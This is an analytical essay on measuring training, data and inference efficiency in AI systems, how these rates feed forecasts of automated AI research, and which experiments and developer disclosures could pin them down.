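Energy is easier to compare across different kinds of chip than operations are. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured it for models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, which they define as having at most 20 billion active parameters. They ran more than 20 such models on eight kinds of chip, using about a million real chat messages and reasoning questions, and sampled the power every 50 milliseconds. Their main measure is

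Intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

For each year, they paired the best small model with what they considered the best local chip.

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

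Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips.

The factor of 3.1 is the rise in the success rate from 23.2 to 71.3 percent. It doesn't show how much less energy a newer model needs to do the same work, because the quality of the work changed too. Mixtral might need far more than 3.1 times the energy to answer 71 percent of the questions correctly, or might be unable to do so at all. The paper also lists the 2023 model under the name of Mixtral's base version, while the 2024 model had been trained to follow instructions. If that name is right, some of the early improvement comes from this extra training.

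The factor of 1.7 is the fall in average power, from about 290 to 170 watts. Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, so a slow chip can draw little power and still use a lot of energy to finish a task. A chip that draws 100 watts for ten seconds uses 1,000 joules, the same as one that draws 200 watts for five seconds, but comparing their power alone would make the first look twice as efficient.

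The gain per joule is 18-fold, which the paper splits into factors of 3.1 for models and 5.9 for chips. The chips' share is larger because newer chips also generate answers faster. Some of that share probably comes from the models, though, since Mixtral uses about 12.9 billion active parameters per token and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the old and new models on the same chip and compare the energy each needs to reach the same success rate.

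Energy per task also depends on how many questions a chip processes at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran most of their tests one question at a time. When they gave a data-centre chip 64 questions at once, accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold with no change to the model. That exceeds the gain they attribute to two years of new chips, so a trend in energy per task means little unless the number of simultaneous questions stays fixed.

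### Tokens per task

Reasoning models made the number of tokens as important as the number of parameters. Suppose an older model has 40 billion active parameters and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. A newer model with 20 billion active parameters that writes 8,000 tokens to solve the same problem uses 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, twice as many.

The result can change again if the models succeed at different rates. METR (2026) describes cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If the older model solves 40 percent of such problems and the newer one 80 percent, both use 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per correct answer. This assumes that a user can recognise a correct answer and that every attempt has the same chance of success.

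Token counts can fall quickly too. Epoch AI compared two runs that both scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, used about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. If the newer model also uses more operations per token, compute fell less than the 8.6-fold drop in tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the models' parameter counts, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much compute was saved.

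Ruiloba Portilla found a similar improvement across many models. From one half-year to the next, the leading models scored higher with the same number of tokens. On most benchmarks, they could also use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Models can therefore need fewer tokens for an old task while developers use more tokens on new ones. People who look at only one of these trends reach opposite conclusions about inference.

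### Is progress coming from higher inference spending?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the gains of reasoning models come from longer outputs. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. The reasoning model's scores rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the tokens it used. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens the earlier model used. He attributed the gap between the two models' scores at that point to better training, and the rest of the improvement to longer outputs.

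| Benchmark | Gain with equal tokens | Further gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the earlier model's, and that cost recurs with every use.

The percentages make the two causes look more separate than they are. Reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of long outputs, as Ord acknowledges, and the earlier model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, so most of the improvement may have needed both the training and the longer outputs. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, but for that pair, the gain at equal inference compute was much smaller than the headline gain.

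*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning improves models little for the compute it uses. On a chart that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the inference gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this figure rests on very little data, since the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes. It also cited a smaller-scale study in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

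Epoch AI objected mainly that inference costs don't stay high. It estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, because smaller models catch up with larger ones, reasoning gets shorter and chips improve. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautioned that the decline might slow once models become too small to do general work, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models.

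Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord looks at the cost of a new capability when it first appears and Epoch AI looks at the cost of the same capability later. Gundlach and colleagues saw both trends in their price data. The important question for the future is whether each new capability arrives at a higher cost relative to the human work it could replace.

Ord tried to measure this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as

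Hourly cost = cost of the agent's attempt ÷ hours a human needs for the same task

The costs come from a METR chart of how time horizons grew with spending. At their most economical points, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, depending on the agent, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. The agents were much more expensive near the limits of what they could do. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and failed half of them.

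Agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The evidence is weaker than that, because he compared only a handful of models and didn't plot their costs against their release dates, and because the prices of some of OpenAI's models were only METR's estimates. Even if o3's hourly cost of $350 is right, it would fall to $120 in about six to eight months at a 5- to 10-fold yearly decline. Such a delay would matter much more if it grew with each new generation of models.

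*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains why higher spending per task need not be a bad sign. A human also costs eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job, so an agent whose cost grows in the same proportion remains equally good value. Redwood counts a gain as inference scaling only if the agent's cost rises as a fraction of a human's. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents handling longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts illustrating this judgement use invented data.

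Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so researchers could measure the quantity he and Redwood disagree about. If time horizons triple in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost rises tenfold, the hourly cost more than triples, and Ord is right. A reader of Redwood's post suggested this comparison of growth rates.

Researchers can't answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR often lets an agent run long after its score has stopped rising. They need each model's release date and its score at several spending limits on the same tasks, along with how long humans took to do those tasks and how much they were paid. They could then compare costs at the point where extra spending stops raising the score much. With token counts and active parameter counts, they could also work out how much of any change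 in cost came from the number of operations rather than from prices.

Two studies that METR cites measured scores at different levels of spending. McFadyen and colleagues (2026) found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, rather than by using less compute on tasks that older models could already do. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who tested simulated cyberattacks, found both kinds of improvement. These findings give Redwood some support, since higher spending alone would not have let the older models do the new tasks. They also show a limit of inference efficiency as a measure, because it can't be used to compare two models on a task that the older one can't do with any amount of compute.

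### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that covers tasks where the score keeps rising with spending. It is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. Agents tend to progress quickly and then stall, while humans start more slowly and keep improving, so their curves of score against spending usually cross.

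METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. It interviewed two leading contributors, had a language model estimate the work behind each record, and concluded that a human needs about $2,500 worth of time to make training 1 percent faster. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, which means that spending $3,300 on either it or a human would make training roughly 1.3 percent faster.

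The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 percent improvement costs $1,000 of human time, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks its $2,500 estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out some of the time people spent thinking and the research they borrowed from. On the other hand, the speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed gain came from changes worth keeping.

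In this test, the horizon is also a poor measure of inference efficiency. In most runs, experiments on rented chips made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost, so halving the model's own inference cost would have cut the total by only 5 to 15 percent. A longer horizon could come from better ideas, fewer wasted experiments or lower prices, as well as from fewer operations.

The measure stops working once an agent beats humans at every budget, because the curves no longer cross. METR describes a simpler ratio for that case, the human's cost of reaching a fixed score divided by the agent's. If human pay is held constant, changes in this ratio reflect changes in the agent's cost of reaching that score. To track inference efficiency, researchers would have to count the agent's operations instead of its cost.

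## What forecasts need to know, and the measurements that would supply it

If AI systems take over part of AI research, the number of operations each research task requires will determine how many automated researchers a laboratory's chips can run at once. Forecasters who want to know whether AI progress could speed itself up therefore need to know how fast inference efficiency is improving, but their current estimates are poor.

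### Inference efficiency and the supply of automated researchers

Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI asks in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) when AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. He calls this a software intelligence explosion. His model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, so slow work on some tasks holds back the rest. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

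Suppose a laboratory's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of 2,000. If instead the share of tasks AI can do rises from 50 to 75 percent, the laboratory still has only 1,000 researchers' worth of AI work, spread over more tasks. Efficiency isn't enough by itself either, because people still have to do the remaining tasks, and they become the bottleneck however many automated researchers there are.

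New ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. For the acceleration to sustain itself in this model, every doubling of cumulative research has to more than double the supply of automated research. Tadepalli estimates whether it does from historical growth rates:

Efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

The growth rate of inference efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input has to exceed 1, with both rates yearly and in natural logarithms. He measures research input by staff numbers at the leading laboratories, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, so inference efficiency has to rise by more than 2.4-fold a year. A similar ratio for capability, which he estimates from METR's time horizons, also has to exceed 1.

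Because no good figure for efficiency existed, Tadepalli pooled four weaker ones. He gave half the weight to the 3.22× a year that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open-weight models. He split the other half equally among three estimates of training efficiency: 2.7× a year from the regression across published language models, 2.5× from image recognition, and 1.09× from the retraining study, counting only the part of the gain that doesn't grow with scale. The pooled rate is 2.5× a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Other ways of combining his figures give quite different results.

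| Estimates used | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| All four, with his weights | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Inference estimate alone | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| All except the 1.09× | 3.0× | 1.26 |
| The three training estimates alone | 1.9× | 0.78 |

The model needs a rate for inference, but one argument for keeping the 1.09× applies to training, where gains that depend on ever larger training runs would stop if compute stayed fixed.

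Tadepalli then drew all six inputs of his model at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as a 49 percent probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span published estimates, which are noisy and describe past AI development. The capability ratio exceeded 1 in 85 percent of draws and the efficiency ratio in 56 percent, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

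He also calculated how much of the variation in whether an explosion happened would disappear if forecasters knew certain inputs exactly. Knowing the efficiency rate would remove 45 percent of it, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. No explosion happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of draws in the fastest fifth.

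The 45 percent may be too low, because Tadepalli set the width of the pooled range by averaging the four sources' uncertainties, which ignores how much the sources disagree. His range runs from 1.5× to 7.5× a year, and the lowest of his four estimates is well below it.

The inference estimate has another weakness in this role, because it includes savings from overtraining and distillation. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing its training compute to make its models cheaper to run. Tadepalli makes this kind of correction for capability, crediting only 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software, but not for efficiency. Fuller use of the chips does belong in his measure because it yields more research per chip, but it can't keep rising, so forecasters need a separate figure for it.

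Even an exact rate would leave much uncertain. The model omits the compute researchers use to run experiments, which many people expect to be a bottleneck. It also never reaches full automation, and it represents AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

Other forecasts rely on training efficiency. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, some of them used the estimate of 3× a year. Replacing it with Ho's guess of 10× would roughly double the returns, because the ratio uses logarithms. But the same forecasts attribute all the gains to research, when many may have come from training larger models with a few scale-dependent methods. Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had before, but he didn't rule it out.

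### How long compute can grow faster than text

Data efficiency matters to forecasts because it determines whether developers can keep making good use of more training compute. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of leading language models grows 5× a year. If developers divide the increase equally between parameters and tokens, the number of tokens they need grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year, but web text grows by only about 3 percent a year. Once developers have used the existing stock, they would need to get about 2.2 times as much out of each unique token each year as they did the year before.

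Repeating the text four times, which works nearly as well as new text, would cover less than two years of growth at that pace. If the Slowrun's multiplier of 12.9, which already includes the benefit of repetition, held for corpora of trillions of tokens, it would cover a little over three years. Overtraining worsens the shortage, and Patel and Han estimate that the leading models are trained on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

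Synthetic text could postpone the problem. Patel and Han argue that if it adds little, the main source of progress in pre-training will stall, though they have no particular reason to think this is happening. They also mention that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested automated researchers could speed up progress on data, since much of that work consists of trying a corpus and seeing how the model performs.

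### A larger grid of recipes and corpora

Repeating Patel and Han's seven-by-seven experiment with 10²¹ operations per run, 100 times the most they used, would show whether the multipliers for recipes and corpora grow or shrink with scale. Each run could train a compute-optimal model of about 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, the 49 runs would take about 34,000 H100-hours. If renting an H100 costs $2 to $3 an hour, the grid would cost roughly $70,000 to $100,000.

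That estimate covers one run per combination, with no tuning. Calculating a compute multiplier also requires results at several compute budgets. Adding budgets of 10²⁰ and 3.16 × 10²⁰ operations and running everything three times would raise the total to about 146,000 hours, or $290,000 to $440,000 at the same rental rates. Tuning the model sizes and learning rates would add to that total. Tuning only at small budgets and extrapolating the settings would save money, but it could put some recipes at a disadvantage.

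With the larger budget, a model would train on OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens more than six times but on each page of a newer corpus only once, a problem that barely arose at 10¹⁹ operations. Researchers could run the grid twice, once with the whole of each corpus and once with only 9 billion tokens from each. Comparing the two grids would separate the benefit of more text from the benefit of better text. Researchers should also add tests of programming and mathematics.

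An experiment needing far less compute could check whether the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale. Gundlach and colleagues stopped their LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ operations, and Ho reports that their project was short of compute. Their curves imply that an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ operations would match a Transformer trained with about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, an advantage of about 57×. That LSTM run would take seven H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, or 56 at 5 percent. Finding good settings would take many more runs, but the experiment would extend the measured range about a hundredfold.

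Even a grid at 10²¹ operations would be far below the scale of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 500,000 times as many operations to train. The grid would also not measure how much newer recipes help keep very large runs stable.

### A yearly series with fixed data

The Slowrun is a good prototype for tracking data efficiency, but its entrants can use more compute with each record and test themselves against the same validation text. A yearly series would need stricter rules. Organisers could fix a corpus of 1 billion tokens and forbid any outside text, including text from models trained on outside text. Each year, they would train models on it using the best published methods and set amounts of compute, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 times what a compute-optimal model uses for one pass, so that gains from extra compute aren't mistaken for better methods.

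The organisers would measure loss on text written after that year's deadline, which nobody could have used to tune an entry. New text may be easier or harder to predict than last year's, so they would keep a set of baseline models, trained on 1 to 32 billion tokens, and score them on the same new text. Comparing each entry with that year's baseline curve would give its data multiplier. The organisers could also train models under the same rules using methods published since 2019, which would show a trend without years of waiting.

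One compute-optimal pass over 1 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A run with 1,000 times as much compute takes about 210 H100-hours, or $420 to $630 at $2 to $3 an hour. Testing ten methods with three runs each would cost $13,000 to $19,000, and the baseline models would add only about 290 H100-hours. The same programme with 10 billion tokens would cost 100 times as much, because the parameter count grows with the token count. The organisers would probably test only a few methods at that size.

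Developers may design methods around the quirks of a frozen corpus. To detect this, the organisers could keep a second corpus secret and rerun the winning methods on it unchanged. Comparing results on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens would show whether the multipliers shrink with scale over that range, but not what happens at 33 trillion.

The series could also answer one of Patel and Han's open questions: whether a developer with a small, high-quality corpus should train on it repeatedly or use a model to write variations on it. One track could allow synthetic text, as long as the model that wrote it was trained only on the frozen corpus.

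### Fixed tasks on fixed hardware

For inference efficiency, the missing record is the amount of computation that successive models need for the same tasks. An institute could keep a private set of tasks at several levels of difficulty and run every important open-weight model on it each quarter. It would record the number of active parameters, the tokens read and written, the energy used and whether each attempt succeeded. An estimate then follows without any prices:

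Operations per success ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

For very long attempts, the operation count should also include the extra term for attention. For each difficulty level, the institute would report the fewest operations any model used to reach a set success rate. It should keep the chips and the number of simultaneous requests constant. Running an old model on new serving software would show how much of any saving came from the software.

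The computing is cheap, at roughly $2,700 to $4,000 a round. Ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, at 20,000 tokens an attempt, use 100 million tokens. A model with 20 billion active parameters would need about 11 H100-hours to process them at 10 percent utilisation. Testing thirty such models at four reasoning settings each would take about 1,350 H100-hours. Measuring energy with one request at a time would take much longer.

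Timing people costs far more. Measuring a trend in operations doesn't require human times, but answering Tadepalli's question does, because he measures the supply of automated research in researcher-equivalents. According to his paper, METR pays the people who time its tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. At those rates, three two-hour attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $225,000 to $750,000. METR's suite already includes 96 software and research tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, but only five of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more have measured times.

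The hardest part is covering models whose developers keep the number of parameters secret. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 performs similarly to its predecessor with 26 percent fewer steps on average. Outsiders can't convert that into a reduction in operations without knowing how many tokens each step takes and how many parameters process each token. Developers could run the tasks themselves, with an outside evaluator watching, and publish only the ratio of the new model's operations to the old one's.

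These tasks would still differ from real research. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness found in real work, and the average task has only 3.2. Tadepalli also counts better work for the same compute as an efficiency gain, and a pass-or-fail score can't measure that gain when the older model would also have passed.

### Post-training from a fixed starting model

To measure post-training, researchers could take one openly released base model and a fixed set of problems with reliable automatic checks, then apply the published methods of successive years. The quantity to track is the compute each method needs to reach a fixed score on new problems. For reinforcement learning, a rough count is

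Post-training compute ≈ 2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens trained on + compute used for grading

Researchers would also record the number of different problems, the number of attempts and the number of expert-written answers separately, because a method that needs fewer expert answers may need more attempts.

For example, a model with 8 billion parameters that makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, at 8,000 tokens an attempt, generates 12.8 billion tokens. Generating them takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and training on all of them takes about 6 × 10²⁰. At 10 percent utilisation for generation and 40 percent for training, one run needs about 1,000 H100-hours. Five methods with three runs each would cost $30,000 to $45,000 at $2 to $3 per H100-hour, plus the cost of grading and tuning.

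The choice of base model could change the result. If its developer had already trained it on worked solutions, some of the gain would have happened before the experiment began. Its size matters too. Ho thinks training for reasoning would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for larger models. Researchers would need at least two base models from different developers, in several sizes. If they added the models' pre-training compute to the total, they could also tell when a laboratory had merely moved compute from one stage to the other.

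### What the laboratories publish about their own research

Open experiments can't show how efficient the leading developers' own methods are. These developers have begun to publish figures about AI's role in their research, but the figures mostly measure activity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI also charts how often agents succeed at its researchers' tasks and gives percentage changes in the chips allocated to reinforcement learning, but it gives no rate for training, data or inference efficiency.

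None of these figures can replace the missing rates. The number of operations a dollar buys at list price shifts with each price change. An agent that works for eight hours without making progress adds as much to the count of workdays as one that solves a problem in the same time. OpenAI cautions that its available compute has grown a lot since 2025, which could explain some of the extra experiments.

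Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. *When AI builds itself* tracks public benchmarks and the share of the company's merged code that Claude writes. In a later study, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Tadepalli couldn't use the study because Anthropic published only the overall shares.

METR (2026) showed that estimates of research speed based on code output are uncertain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic formula gives a gain in research output of the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold. If AI helps mostly with unimportant code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could fall further if the new code is simply longer. None of these estimates measures how much compute the research saved.

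The best evidence is probably inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and on improvements in chip utilisation, inference efficiency and data efficiency. Those are nearly all the quantities outsiders lack. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

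METR reported that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

By a rough calculation, this could raise the yearly gain in training efficiency from 3× to about 20×. The calculation assumes that about 52 percent of earlier progress came from software and the rest from more training compute, as in the benchmark study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. If compute kept contributing at its old pace while total progress became 1.9 times as fast, software progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast, and 3^2.7 is roughly 20. The assumed split comes from public models and may be wrong for Anthropic. METR also warned,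 according to Infobae, that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement. Still, Tadepalli's price data end in November 2025, so his efficiency rate could already be out of date.

A faster rate wouldn't necessarily raise his ratio, because AI assistance also adds to the denominator, research input. Staff numbers don't include that assistance, so forecasters would need both the rate and the total research input for the same period.

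METR also found no sign that a lack of data, compute or ideas would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

### What developers would have to disclose

A short list of numbers for each major model would let outsiders do most of the missing calculations.

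| Figure | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Unique training tokens, by kind of text | Comparing how much text successive models needed |
| Number of passes over each kind | Separating unique tokens from the total in 6ND |
| Share of synthetic text, and the compute used to produce it | Including the teacher models in the total |
| Post-training compute, divided into generating, grading and updating | Measuring the efficiency of all of training |
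| Inference compute per task on a fixed set of tasks | Measuring inference efficiency without prices |

With these figures, analysts could distinguish a change in efficiency from a shift of compute between stages or a longer training run, but they would still not know whether a gain came from better methods or better data.

Developers currently choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" and calls for more systematic collection. OpenAI has said that the law should require companies like itself to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Such a requirement would help forecasters only if it covered resources as well as activity.

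### Secrecy, gaming and misleading small runs

Developers have reasons to keep these figures private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions in METR's report. He wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

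His argument is stronger for methods and the make-up of a training corpus than for rates. If a developer reports that its inference efficiency rose threefold last year, rivals learn that such a gain is possible but not how to repeat it. Developers could give the sensitive inputs to an auditor and publish rounded yearly rates after a delay. Even coarsely rounded rates would help, because they could distinguish 2× a year, which is below Tadepalli's threshold of 2.4×, from 3×, which is above it. OpenAI has already published percentage changes in chip allocation without giving absolute figures. METR's experience suggests that the parties should agree before the audit begins on which figures will be public, since Anthropic could otherwise remove whatever it liked.

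Companies may also skew the numbers. A developer preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, benefits from looking efficient, while one whose safety policy requires more precautions once research speeds up benefits from looking slow. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Private tasks and outside observers would make cheating harder, but a developer could still overtrain a small model on similar problems so that it does the fixed tasks with little inference compute. The institute should therefore record each model's training compute alongside its inference compute, and replace some tasks every year while keeping enough old ones to compare results across years.

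The objection to small experiments is harder to answer. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some ideas that would work at large scale probably fail in small tests, too. Running each design at three or more scales would at least show which multipliers change with scale, and a few larger runs could test the extrapolation. Training only the oldest and newest recipes with 10²³ operations each would take about 140,000 H100-hours, or $280,000 to $420,000 at $2 to $3 an hour. If the gap between them matched the prediction from the smaller runs, forecasters would have reason to trust the curves up to 10²³ operations, about one five-thousandth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Only the leading developers can check the curves beyond that.
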